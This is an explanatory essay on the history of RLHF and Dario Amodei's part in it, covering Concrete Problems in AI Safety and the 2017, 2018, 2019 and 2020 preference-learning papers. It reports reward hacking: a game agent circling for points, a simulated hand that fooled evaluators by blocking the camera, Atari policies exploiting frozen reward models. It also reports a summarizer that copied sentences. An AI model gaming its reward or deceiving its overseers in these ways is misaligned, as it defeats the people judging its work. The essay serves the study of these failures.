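# Dario Amodei's role in learning from human preferences and early RLHF

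## Why Amodei wanted machines to learn goals from people

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes himself on his website as "the co-inventor" of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior instead of on a goal written by a programmer, and it is now a standard step in making chatbots. The evidence for his claim is three papers he co-wrote while working at the AI laboratory OpenAI. Paul Christiano led the first, in 2017, on video games and simulated robots. Daniel Ziegler (2019) and Nisan Stiennon (2020) led the other two, on language models. The phrase "the co-inventor" leaves open how many other inventors there were and who did what.

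### Reward functions and reward models

Almost anyone can tell whether a living room has been tidied well, but writing down what they looked for is much harder. A rule like "nothing on the floor" would forbid a floor lamp, and "everything in a cupboard" would include things that should stay out. A rule with enough exceptions to be right for one room would be pages long and would still fail in another room.

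Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. The system, called the policy, is a rule that turns observations, such as camera images of a room, into actions, such as picking up an object. In ordinary RL, a programmer writes a reward function that scores the policy's behavior, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The algorithm judges behavior only by this score. If the function gives a point for every object off the floor, a robot earns the same point for throwing a lamp out of the window as for putting it away.

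In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), an interview with Robert Wiblin for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Amodei pointed out that chess and Go are enormously complicated to play well, but a short script can check who won. Most real tasks lack such a script. His example was holding a good conversation, which takes a great deal of information to specify. A programmer who tries to write it all out will probably make a mistake, and a short description will leave out most of what matters.

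RLHF replaces the written function with a reward model, a neural network that learns to predict which behavior people prefer. A person watches two clips of the robot tidying and picks the better one. From many such choices, the network learns a scoring rule that accounts for them. The policy is trained against those scores, and the person then compares clips of its new behavior. The person only has to recognize a tidy room. The drawback is that the policy now pursues a prediction of human approval, which can be wrong.

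Chatbot developers use much the same method. According to slides hosted by CERN, they first train a network to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. They then train a "preference model" on feedback from people or AI, and use RL to make the network write responses that the preference model scores highly.

### From speech recognition to safety

Amodei earned a doctorate in biophysics and moved into AI at the Chinese technology company Baidu, where he helped lead a speech-recognition project, Deep Speech 2. He traced his interest in safety partly to that work. He told the risk researcher Seth Baum that a recognizer could perform extremely well on American speakers in a quiet room and terribly on accents or background noise (Conn 2016, *Transcript*). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from advanced technology, published their conversation. Amodei then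 went to Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. While he was at Google, its photo software labeled Black people as gorillas. Nobody had intended this, and he later told Wiblin that the network gave no indication that it couldn't classify the photos reliably. By 2016 he was working on RL, where systems act on the world directly and mistakes can do physical damage.

Amodei joined OpenAI in about July 2016. He told Wiblin that a year later its safety team consisted of himself and Christiano, with a third person about to start. TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017), a podcast episode from that November, described him as the team lead for safety research. The team worked on robustness (behaving well in unfamiliar conditions) and alignment (pursuing the goals people actually have). A speaker's biography for Microsoft's *Fireside Chat with Dario Amodei* listed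 "integrating humans into the training loop of RL agents" among the team's topics. He later became OpenAI's vice president of research and worked on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. In December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that he was leaving to start a project with several colleagues, and that project became Anthropic.

### The 2016 agenda

Shortly before he joined OpenAI, Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which describes how a machine-learning system might do harm that its designers never intended. He and Chris Olah, both at Google Brain, contributed equally, and Christiano was one of the four other authors. The paper sorts accidents by where in the design process things go wrong, and uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its example throughout.

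Sometimes the designer has specified the wrong objective. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across the room has no reason to steer around a vase, and Amodei and colleagues called such damage a negative side effect. A wrong objective can also lead to reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without doing what the designers wanted. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can close its eyes. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. If a designer notices that a hard-working robot uses a lot of bleach and rewards bleach use, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues thought these failures had common causes beyond careless design, such as the robot's partial view of its surroundings, and that research could therefore tackle them in general.

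In other cases the designer has a good way of judging the work, but it takes too long to use often. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of judging a cleaning robot by how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the office. Nobody can spend those hours on every training attempt, so training has to rely on quicker measures such as visible dirt, which a robot can reduce by hiding the mess. The paper calls this problem scalable oversight, a term that now covers methods for judging AI work that people cannot easily evaluate unaided. Amodei described a household example to Baum. A robot that asks its owner about every object before throwing it away will always do the right thing, but no one would buy it. A useful robot has to learn from a few answers that a ticket for yesterday's concert is rubbish and one for tomorrow's is valuable.

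The remaining accidents involve a system with a sound objective, either while it is still learning or when it moves to an environment unlike the one it was trained in. They have less to do with RLHF, which is meant to address problems with objectives and oversight.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed semi-supervised RL as an approach to oversight. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, but researchers judge it on all of them. One way to fill the gaps is to train a model that predicts the missing rewards. The paper suggested starting with simple control problems, such as balancing a pole, with the reward visible on a random 10 percent of attempts. Atari games would come next, then harder tasks such as robot locomotion, where a person might supply the rewards directly. This proposal is close to a plan for the 2017 paper "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human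 Preferences."

Amodei was there at the start of OpenAI's work on learning a reward from people, but the idea was older, which bears on whether to call him a "co-inventor". The paper credits Christian Daniel and colleagues with studying a version of reward prediction in 2014, using direct human feedback as the reward. Much of the thinking on semi-supervised RL also seems to have been Christiano's. A footnote says that discussion "draws heavily on an informal essay" by one of the paper's authors, and the reference list gives the blog it appeared on as Christiano's.

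"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also describes problems with learned rewards. Inputs designed to fool a neural network often succeed, and a learned reward function may give absurdly high scores to unusual behavior that no one has checked. Training the reward model in advance and then freezing it would keep the agent from tampering with it, but the model could then learn nothing further from people.

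*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) criticized their 2016 scheme. It matched three of the problems with real-world cases and looked for aspects of each that such frameworks do not adequately address. The 2016 scheme locates every accident in the technical design process, which leaves little room for causes such as the decision to deploy a system at all.

### The boat race

Six months after the paper, Amodei had a real case of reward hacking, which he and Jack Clark described in the OpenAI post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016). OpenAI had been training an RL agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. A human player understands that the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would track the racing well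 enough and put the game into an internal benchmark.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without needing to finish.

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) later explained the failure in terms of shaping rewards, which are bonuses for steps toward a goal. Shaping rewards make learning easier but can change which behavior gets the most reward unless they are "potential-based". The potential-based bonus for a move is Φ(new) − Φ(old), where Φ is a value assigned to every position. Without discounting of later rewards, a boat going in a circle would therefore lose on one part of the loop whatever it gained on the rest. The CoastRunners targets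 gave points on every lap and took none away.

Clark and Amodei suggested three possible remedies: an agent could imitate human players, infer from many similar games that the goal of a race is to finish, or learn from human feedback on its attempts. They wrote that "a very small amount of evaluative feedback" might have stopped the circling. This is plausible, since anyone comparing a burning boat circling a lagoon with a boat heading for the finish would choose the second, but the post didn't test it. They also repeated the warning that a learned reward could have "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no sensible goal.

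The boat example supports a narrow point that Amodei made to Wiblin, that a person can look at a reward, think they know what it means, and be badly wrong about the behavior it leads to. Expert researchers made this mistake with a game simple enough to watch on a screen. But OpenAI had not written the faulty reward. It had borrowed a score that the game's makers meant for people, who want to win the race anyway, and an engineer free to change the scoring could have rewarded finishing instead.

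### Mundane failures and dangerous ones

Amodei's larger worry was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. He told Wiblin he saw no reason in principle why a sufficiently powerful AGI could not destroy humanity if people handled safety badly enough. He did not think this was the likely outcome, though by his account researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of very advanced AI, did. He said there was a "maybe more than 50%" chance that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as it got closer. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if there is never a fire.

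He concluded from this that the best thing to do was to "study the relatively mundane things that go wrong in AI systems today", as he told Wired in a remark that Axios quoted. Google Research's *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), which announced *Concrete Problems*, had similarly described the five problems as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems".

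Amodei held that AI systems can make the same mistake at any level of power, and he wanted what he called a thread running from short-term problems to long-term ones. The photo software failed on faces unlike those in its training data. An AGI that had learned in a simulation might fail similarly once it was acting in the real world, with far worse results. Researchers who studied the mistake in weak systems could test their ideas, then update their techniques as systems grew stronger. He put great weight on testing because he thought that long chains of reasoning about future machines never get checked against anything and that people fool themselves easily.

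In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), the programmer and blogger Jeff Kaufman summarized a version of Amodei's argument that applies directly to learning from people. An intelligent system makes predictions, acts on them, and has goals. Researchers had put most of their effort into prediction and action, because the goal is trivial to state for problems like Go or handwriting. In 2017 the neglect of goals mainly limited AI's uses, but it would become dangerous if prediction and action got far enough ahead, because people would reach AGI with little practice in giving a machine a complicated goal. Amodei wanted the work on goals to catch up first. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post he wrote with Christiano and Alex Ray about the 2017 paper, accordingly presented the removal of hand-written goals as a step toward safe AI.

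Kaufman asked why anyone would need to do this work for altruistic reasons, since companies want their systems to do as they are told. Amodei replied that the work has short-term benefits but larger long-term ones, so companies will tend to do too little of it.

A method for training systems on goals that nobody can write down also makes those systems more useful. Amodei told Wiblin that he was not trying to slow AI down and that, if anything, his work might speed it up a little, though he called that "probably a minor effect".

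### Would the work carry over?

Experiments on weak systems help little if the worst problems of very capable systems have no counterpart in weak ones. A boat in a video game cannot deceive the person watching it, and that person can judge its racing at a glance. MIRI's research agenda started from the problems to expect in highly capable systems. A talk on the agenda, which the Future of Life Institute published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, listed actions that are hard to evaluate and edge cases that technically satisfy the goal among these problems. Those two closely resemble scalable oversight and reward hacking, so the two camps agreed on more of the problems than one might expect. They disagreed about whether experiments on weak systems were the way to make progress on them.

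Amodei conceded to Wiblin that there were "almost certainly" problems specific to powerful systems, and that short-term work might not generalize. Some of his colleagues at OpenAI saw the 2017 paper as ordinary machine learning with no clear connection to AGI. But Amodei doubted that anyone could identify the problems specific to powerful systems in advance, so he thought it made sense to start with problems people could already see, choosing those that looked conceptually general. If that work didn't generalize, the field would still have gained some useful machine learning, and safety work would have to wait.

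This is a reasonable argument for where to start, but it gives little reason to think the solutions will carry over, and it depends on there being time to adapt them. Amodei seems to have known this, because Kaufman also reports him saying that the risk would be much higher if AGI needed only extensions of existing methods and a lot of scaling.

The weak point of RLHF is the human judge. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Amodei made the public case for the method in a 2017 Wall Street Journal article, *Protecting Against AI's Existential Threat*, which presented training with regular human feedback as a way to create AI that poses no threat to humanity. Amodei made a more modest claim when he spoke to Wiblin in July 2017, calling the method "one little bit of progress" on one safety problem. He said it would still have to scale and to cope with AI systems that try to trick the people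 judging them. In 2023, Sutskever and Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 human preferences paper, wrote in a passage quoted by The Washington Times that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us".

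## The 2017 paper: learning a goal from comparisons of video clips

The "little bit of progress" that Amodei described to Wiblin was a paper published about three weeks earlier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without showing them any score. People watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one, and those choices were the agents' only guidance about their goal.

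Researchers had trained machines on human feedback before, but only on simple tasks. RL systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and nobody could score all of it. Christiano and colleagues had people review less than 1 percent of what the policy did, and a reward model (which they called a "reward predictor") scored the rest.

### How the training works

One of the simulated robots, Hopper, is a single jointed leg, and the researchers wanted it to do backflips. At first the policy acts at random and the leg flails. The software cuts clips of 1 to 2 seconds from the leg's attempts and shows a person two of them. The person chooses the clip that looks more like a backflip, or answers "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the software discards any pair the person can't judge.

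The person's choices train the reward model, the reward model's scores train the policy, and the policy's new attempts provide new clips to compare. Early on, the person may be choosing between two falls, and later between a clumsy flip and a cleaner one.

The policy continues to train while the person compares clips and the reward model updates. On the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from the untrained policy, and the rate of new comparisons then fell as training went on. This gave the reward model a reasonable start and left some human time for judging behavior that only appeared later.

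Most of the people comparing clips were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. Their instructions were to "select the one in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in the clip. Before comparing Atari clips, they had to play the game for five minutes. Each comparison took them 3 to 5 seconds on average.

The researchers asked for comparisons because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. On the robotics tasks, training on comparisons also worked much better than training on scores, even when a computer supplied exact scores. On Atari, neither was consistently better. Single frames were a poor substitute for clips because people needed a moment to understand even a single frame.

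### From choices to rewards

The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip, based on what the policy observed and did. Adding these up gives the clip a total, R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first is:

P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for turning paired comparisons into scores. Chess ratings use the same idea. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

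If the totals are 2 and 1, the formula gives e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73 percent. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. The prediction then becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 71 percent.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Formally, it minimizes this loss, summed over all the comparisons:

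loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(1 over 2) + μ₂ log P(2 over 1)]

Here μ₁ is 1 if the person chose the first clip and 0 if they chose the second, μ₂ is the reverse, and both are ½ for a tie. In the example, choosing the first clip adds about 0.35 to the loss and choosing the second adds about 1.23, so surprising answers change the model more. The allowance for random answers limits this effect by capping every prediction at 95 percent, so one misclick adds at most about 3 to the loss.

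The person never says which moment made a clip better, so the model has to infer this from many clips that share some moments and differ in others. Comparisons also don't determine the reward's zero point, since adding the same amount to the reward for every moment wouldn't change any prediction. The researchers therefore rescaled the rewards to a standard average and spread before training the policy on them.

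Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models, usually three, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and averaged the results. They also used the models to choose which pairs of clips to ask about. The software drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and selected those on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks, this led to worse performance than choosing pairs at random. The researchers called the method a "crude approximation" to asking the most informative question.

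### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

To measure how well this worked, the researchers mostly used tasks that already had a reward function and hid it from the policy. In the Atari games, they blacked out the score and also hid when games ended, because ending a game when the player dies would reveal that dying matters. For comparison, they trained some policies on the real reward and others on answers from a simulated labeler, a program that always picked the clip with the higher real reward.

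On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons per task were enough to come close to ordinary RL. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as effective as simulated ones to equally effective. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, where human answers were clearly more effective. People were instructed to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint. The reward function also had a bonus for staying upright, but it worked less well.

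Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. Human feedback usually did about as well as simulated feedback or slightly worse. On Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid changing the color of its blocks, the policy trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. On Enduro, a driving game about overtaking, the policy trained on human feedback beat the one trained on the game's score. A policy exploring at random rarely manages to pass a car, so ordinary RL had little to learn from, but labelers gave credit for any progress toward passing. The score-trained policy used A3C, an RL algorithm that is weak at Enduro. Another standard algorithm, DQN, got results comparable to those from human feedback using the score alone.

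Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), safety researchers at DeepMind, were blunter about the failures than the paper, writing in *Learning through human feedback* that the system "failed to work at all" on "a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout". The paper reports substantial progress on Breakout, but its scores for that game come from simulated feedback. All the human results are single runs, while the simulated ones are averages of three or five runs, so small differences between human and simulated feedback don't mean much.

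The backflip had no existing reward function. The Hopper robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro driver learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers gave the feedback for all three behaviors themselves, and the evidence that the training worked is video.

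The paper says it is "unclear how to hand-engineer a reward function" for behaviors like the backflip. But in OpenAI's post about the work, Amodei and colleagues included a reward function for the backflip, a few lines of code that had taken them two hours to write. It produced a backflip, though they thought it "a lot less elegant" than the one trained by feedback. The backflip therefore shows that feedback can be quicker and give a nicer result, but not that it can teach something no one could have programmed.

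Christiano and colleagues estimated that the computing for one Atari run cost about $25 and five hours of labeling at the US minimum wage about $36. They concluded that cutting the number of comparisons much further would bring little benefit.

### Two ways to get the wrong behavior

Christiano and colleagues also tried gathering all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. The reward model then learned from clips of a policy that could barely play, and had no feedback on what the policy did once it improved. On Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same few moves. Leike and colleagues described this as reward hacking, because the model overestimated the reward in situations where it had no feedback and the policy learned to reach those situations. Christiano and colleagues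 concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy trains.

The other failure happened while people were still giving feedback. Amodei and colleagues described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. They fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

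These failures need different remedies. In Pong, the reward model mispredicted what people would prefer, and a few comparisons of endless rallies would have corrected it. With the robot hand, the model could predict people's choices correctly and still reward the trick, because the people were wrong about what they saw. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the trick. The white lines helped because someone had noticed the problem and could see its cause.

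OpenAI and DeepMind said at the time that the method would help with safety. Besides removing the need for hand-written goals, it was supposed to let a person in the loop "spot and correct any undesired behaviours", as Leike and colleagues put it. Both organizations' posts were open about the failures, and OpenAI's said that the method is only as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct. But the robot hand is a counterexample to the claim about spotting undesired behavior, even though a better view would have been enough to check the result.

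### Who did what

The paper's six authors are, in order, Christiano, Jan Leike, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic, Shane Legg and Amodei. Leike, Martic and Legg were at DeepMind, and the other three did their work at OpenAI. In the conference version, Christiano and colleagues listed Brown at Google Brain and explained in a footnote that he had done the work at OpenAI. The last author on a machine-learning paper is often the senior person on the project, which would fit Amodei's position as head of the safety team, but Christiano and colleagues don't say who contributed what. OpenAI's post names Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray in alphabetical order, so Amodei's first place there is weak evidence about his role.

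Christiano says he had been writing about the idea since 2015. When he started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he considered using only simulated feedback to show that a practical number of judgments was enough. He says Amodei, who was his manager, convinced him that going straight to feedback from real people would be more compelling.

This changed what the paper could show. A simulated labeler relies on a reward function that someone has already written, so experiments with simulated labelers alone would not have shown whether the method could teach goals that lack one. They would also have missed how people's feedback differs, including their helpful preference for an upright Ant and their confusion over Qbert. On Christiano's account, then, he already had the idea when the project began, and Amodei shaped the experiment.

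Researchers outside OpenAI had already worked on the idea. Christiano and colleagues say their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as *APRIL* (2012), by Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, and a 2014 paper from the same group. *APRIL* combined RL with preferences that the system actively asks for. Akrour's group worked on small problems, with at most four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), and assumed that the reward was a simple weighted sum of hand-chosen features. They also asked people to compare whole attempts. The 2017 team used short clips instead, and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time. Their method of asking for comparisons came from Aaron Wilson and colleagues (2012), who had tested it only with simulated answers.

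Another precursor was TAMER, a 2009 method in which a person scores an agent's actions in real time and the agent learns a reward model from the scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes TAMER as one of the first approaches similar to modern RLHF, but treats the 2017 paper as the "primary reference". Christiano and colleagues claimed to have scaled learning from human feedback up to deep neural networks and far more complex behavior than before, which seems a fair description of what was new.

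### The Atari follow-up

Amodei was again the last of six authors, most of them at DeepMind, on a sequel by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. It tried to fix two weaknesses of the method. A policy that explores at random may never do anything worth comparing, and a person comparing pairs of clips conveys only a few hundred bits of information an hour. The researchers therefore first trained the policy to imitate recordings of an expert game tester. Training then continued much as before, with up to 6,800 comparisons per game. They used DQN-style learning instead of A3C, and chose clips at random because asking about clips on which the reward models disagreed had brought no improvement.

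They tested nine games, three of them very hard to explore, and a simulated labeler made most of the comparisons. The table gives average scores for the tester, the policy trained on the learned reward, and a similar policy trained on the game's own score. The learned-reward results use simulated comparisons, plus automatic ones in which the tester's clips ranked above the policy's early attempts.

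| Game | Human tester | Learned reward | Game's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

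Ibarz and colleagues reported that their method beat pure imitation on seven of the nine games and played Pong and Enduro at a "strictly superhuman" level, though the human standard was not always high, since the tester lost at Pong on average. Demonstrations helped most in games where exploration was hard. Comparisons alone made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye.

The very low Seaquest score shows a limit of comparisons. The player has to bring a submarine up for air, and the policy never learned to do this. A choice between two clips records which is better but not by how much, so rewards of 10 and 11 produce the same answer as rewards of 10 and 100. The reward model failed to learn how much more collecting divers and bringing them to the surface was worth than continuing to shoot.

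Real labelers did worse than the simulated one on three games and better only on Beamrider. They made mistakes in 5 to 10 percent of comparisons, and their attempts to help also backfired. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although dying doesn't lower the game's score, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout they favored hitting the ball over scoring, so the policy could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. Similar coaching had helped on Ant and Enduro in 2017, so it doesn't reliably help or hurt.

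The last experiment tested reward hacking directly. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new policies on them from scratch. This never significantly improved performance, even though the new policies had a finished reward model from the start. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the policies found loopholes, and predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed. When feedback continues during training, these loopholes show up in the clips and the labeler can mark them down. The researchers saw only temporary dips of this kind during normal training, and concluded that continuing human feedback is effective at preventing reward hacking in Atari. In most of these experiments, however, the feedback came from a program that read the true score and so couldn't be fooled. A person who could be fooled, as with the robot hand, would not have corrected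 the exploit.

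## The 2019 and 2020 papers: human preferences applied to language models

Games and simulated robots were convenient for testing RLHF, but people mostly explain what they want in words. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text. The policy was now a language model, and its behavior was the text it wrote. The model started as a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

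A labeler read the start of a text and picked the best of four continuations. Reading the start takes time, so offering four options instead of two gave the researchers more information from each reading. They fitted a reward model to these choices much as in 2017, except that the model gave a single score to each whole text. The reward model began as a copy of the language model because scoring text requires some understanding of language.

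### The KL penalty

GPT-2 already wrote fluent English, but training it heavily to maximize a reward could ruin that fluency. In one test, the reward came from a program that had learned from Amazon reviews to rate how positive a text was. When nothing constrained the training, the model wrote strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

Ziegler and colleagues prevented this by subtracting a penalty from the score:

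R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the score for a text, π is the probability that the policy would write that text, ρ is the probability that the original model would, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy trains on R instead of r.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reward model gives a score of 3 to some cheerful gibberish and 2 to a pleasant, ordinary sentence. The policy has become a million times as likely as the original model to write the gibberish, but only twice as likely to write the sentence. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so the gibberish loses 1.38 and ends up with 1.62. The logarithm of 2 is about 0.7, so the sentence loses 0.07 and ends up with 1.93, which is now the higher score.

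The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so modest differences per token multiply into a large ratio. If the policy is about 1.8 times as likely as the original model to choose each of 24 tokens in a row, it is about a million times as likely to produce the whole text.

The average of log(π/ρ) over everything the policy writes is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty keeps the policy's writing varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. Ziegler and colleagues took the idea from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and others.

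Even with the penalty, a policy can change a great deal if the reward is high enough. The policy with the highest expected R gives each text a probability proportional to ρ × exp(r/β). If two texts were equally probable under the original model and β is 0.1, one extra point of reward makes one of them about 22,000 times as likely as the other. The penalty doesn't measure whether the reward model is accurate enough to justify such a change.

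### Happy stories and copied summaries

The first tasks were to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" or a "vividly descriptive" way. After the model was trained on 5,000 comparisons per task, labelers preferred its text to the untuned model's text 88 percent of the time for happiness and 86 percent for description. In one passage, three characters walk up to the counter of a police station. In the untuned model's continuation, one of them asks to speak to an officer, while in the trained model's, the constable stands up and smiles, "obviously pleased to see them". Labelers also preferred the trained model 77 percent of the time to one trained using the program that rated reviews. Training on 20,000 comparisons brought no clear improvement over 5,000.

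Summarizing was harder. The researchers used 60,000 comparisons for each of two collections, one of Reddit posts and one of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Both came with summaries written by people, which for Reddit were the posters' own "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") lines.

| Result for the trained summarizer | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Copied whole sentences | 71% | 98% |
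| Labelers preferred it to the human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| Labelers preferred it to the text's first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
| Accurate summaries, out of 30 checked | 26 | 29 |
| Same check, for a model trained to imitate human summaries | 8 | 19 |

Ziegler and colleagues called the tuned model a "smart copier". It copied a Reddit post's first three words 28 percent of the time overall, but almost never when the post opened with something like "hi" or "okay". This selectivity may not have come from the feedback, since the untuned model skipped such openings too.

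Sentences copied from an article are usually true, and the instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. This doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written. In OpenAI's 2019 post about the work, *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences*, the researchers said they disagreed with the labelers and found the human summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message. They suspected that labelers, who wanted to work fast, were following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". Labelers can spot a copied sentence very easily, but they have to read the article properly to check a paraphrase.

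The agreement figures fit this explanation. When two of the researchers picked the best of four Reddit summaries, they chose the same one 61 percent of the time. A researcher and a labeler agreed only 38 percent of the time, and random choices would agree 25 percent of the time. The researchers didn't catch the problem at the time, partly because they collected comparisons online (continuously while the policy trained). Labels had to come back in about 30 minutes, which left little time to check them. By the time the labeling company identified a poor labeler, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers.

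The 96 percent figure is therefore evidence that the training worked, but toward the wrong goal. The people who judged the final summaries came from the same labeling service as those who had trained the model, so they probably shared the same habits. The KL penalty did little to prevent copying, because copied sentences are fluent. As with the robot hand, more feedback of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

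### The sign error

While working on the happy-story task, the team changed some code and accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced nonsense, because it would also have turned the KL penalty into a reward for drifting away from GPT-2, and a policy trained that way soon stops writing English. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, which cancelled the first reversal and left the penalty working as intended. The policy therefore maximized −r − β log(π/ρ), which favors text in good English that people would rate very low.

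The instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low. The policy quickly learned to write only such text, even when the opening was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". Because the researchers were asleep during training, they discovered the problem only after the run had finished.

OpenAI and DeepMind had said in 2017 that a person in the loop could spot and correct undesired behavior. Here any labeler could have spotted it but could respond only with a low rating, and because the sign was reversed, low ratings trained the policy to write more of it. Ziegler and colleagues suggested copying Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, so that a labeler could halt a training run that had gone wrong.

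### Better labels and bigger models

The follow-up paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), dealt mainly with the labeling. The researchers switched to collecting labels in batches, as the 2019 team had planned. They sent labelers a large batch of comparisons, retrained the reward model on all the labels collected so far, trained a policy against it, and included the new policy's summaries in later batches. Working in batches gave them time to check the labels before using them.

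The researchers also worked much more closely with the labelers. They hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, so there was no reward for rushing, according to OpenAI's accompanying blog post, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. New labelers did paid practice comparisons and learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before seeing a Reddit post, labelers wrote down what they took its summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. Labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room, and the researchers let the weakest performers go.

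Labelers now agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. These figures come from a subset of the comparisons; for all the comparisons used in training, Stiennon and colleagues estimated that labelers agreed with researchers 73 percent of the time. The figures aren't comparable with those from 2019, because labelers were now choosing between two summaries and random answers would agree half the time. Even so, labelers now agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other, which was far from true before.

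The new labelers also complicated the 2019 diagnosis. On news articles, they too preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary, and they still slightly preferred them after a correction for length. Stiennon and colleagues looked at 20 cases where the preference was strong. In 13, the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article. The human summaries were highlights from news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable, so the 2019 labelers were probably right about some of the news summaries, whatever shortcuts they took. On Reddit posts, simple copying did poorly with the new labelers, which supports the original diagnosis there.

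The models were larger too, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, in the style of OpenAI's newer GPT-3. Training on human feedback started from a model that had already learned to imitate the Reddit posters' own summaries. Labelers preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model over the posters' summaries 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the posters, the figure was 43 percent. The 61 percent is more convincing than the previous year's 96 percent because the researchers now had good reason to trust the labelers.

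Some of the gain came from longer summaries, which labelers tended to prefer. The models learned to write up to the limit of 48 tokens. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted labelers' choices from the two summaries' relative lengths and the policies that had written them. They estimated that at equal lengths, the 6.7-billion-parameter model would have won 65 percent of comparisons against human summaries, down from about 70 percent. Length accounted for about a third of its lead over a model of the same size trained only to imitate.

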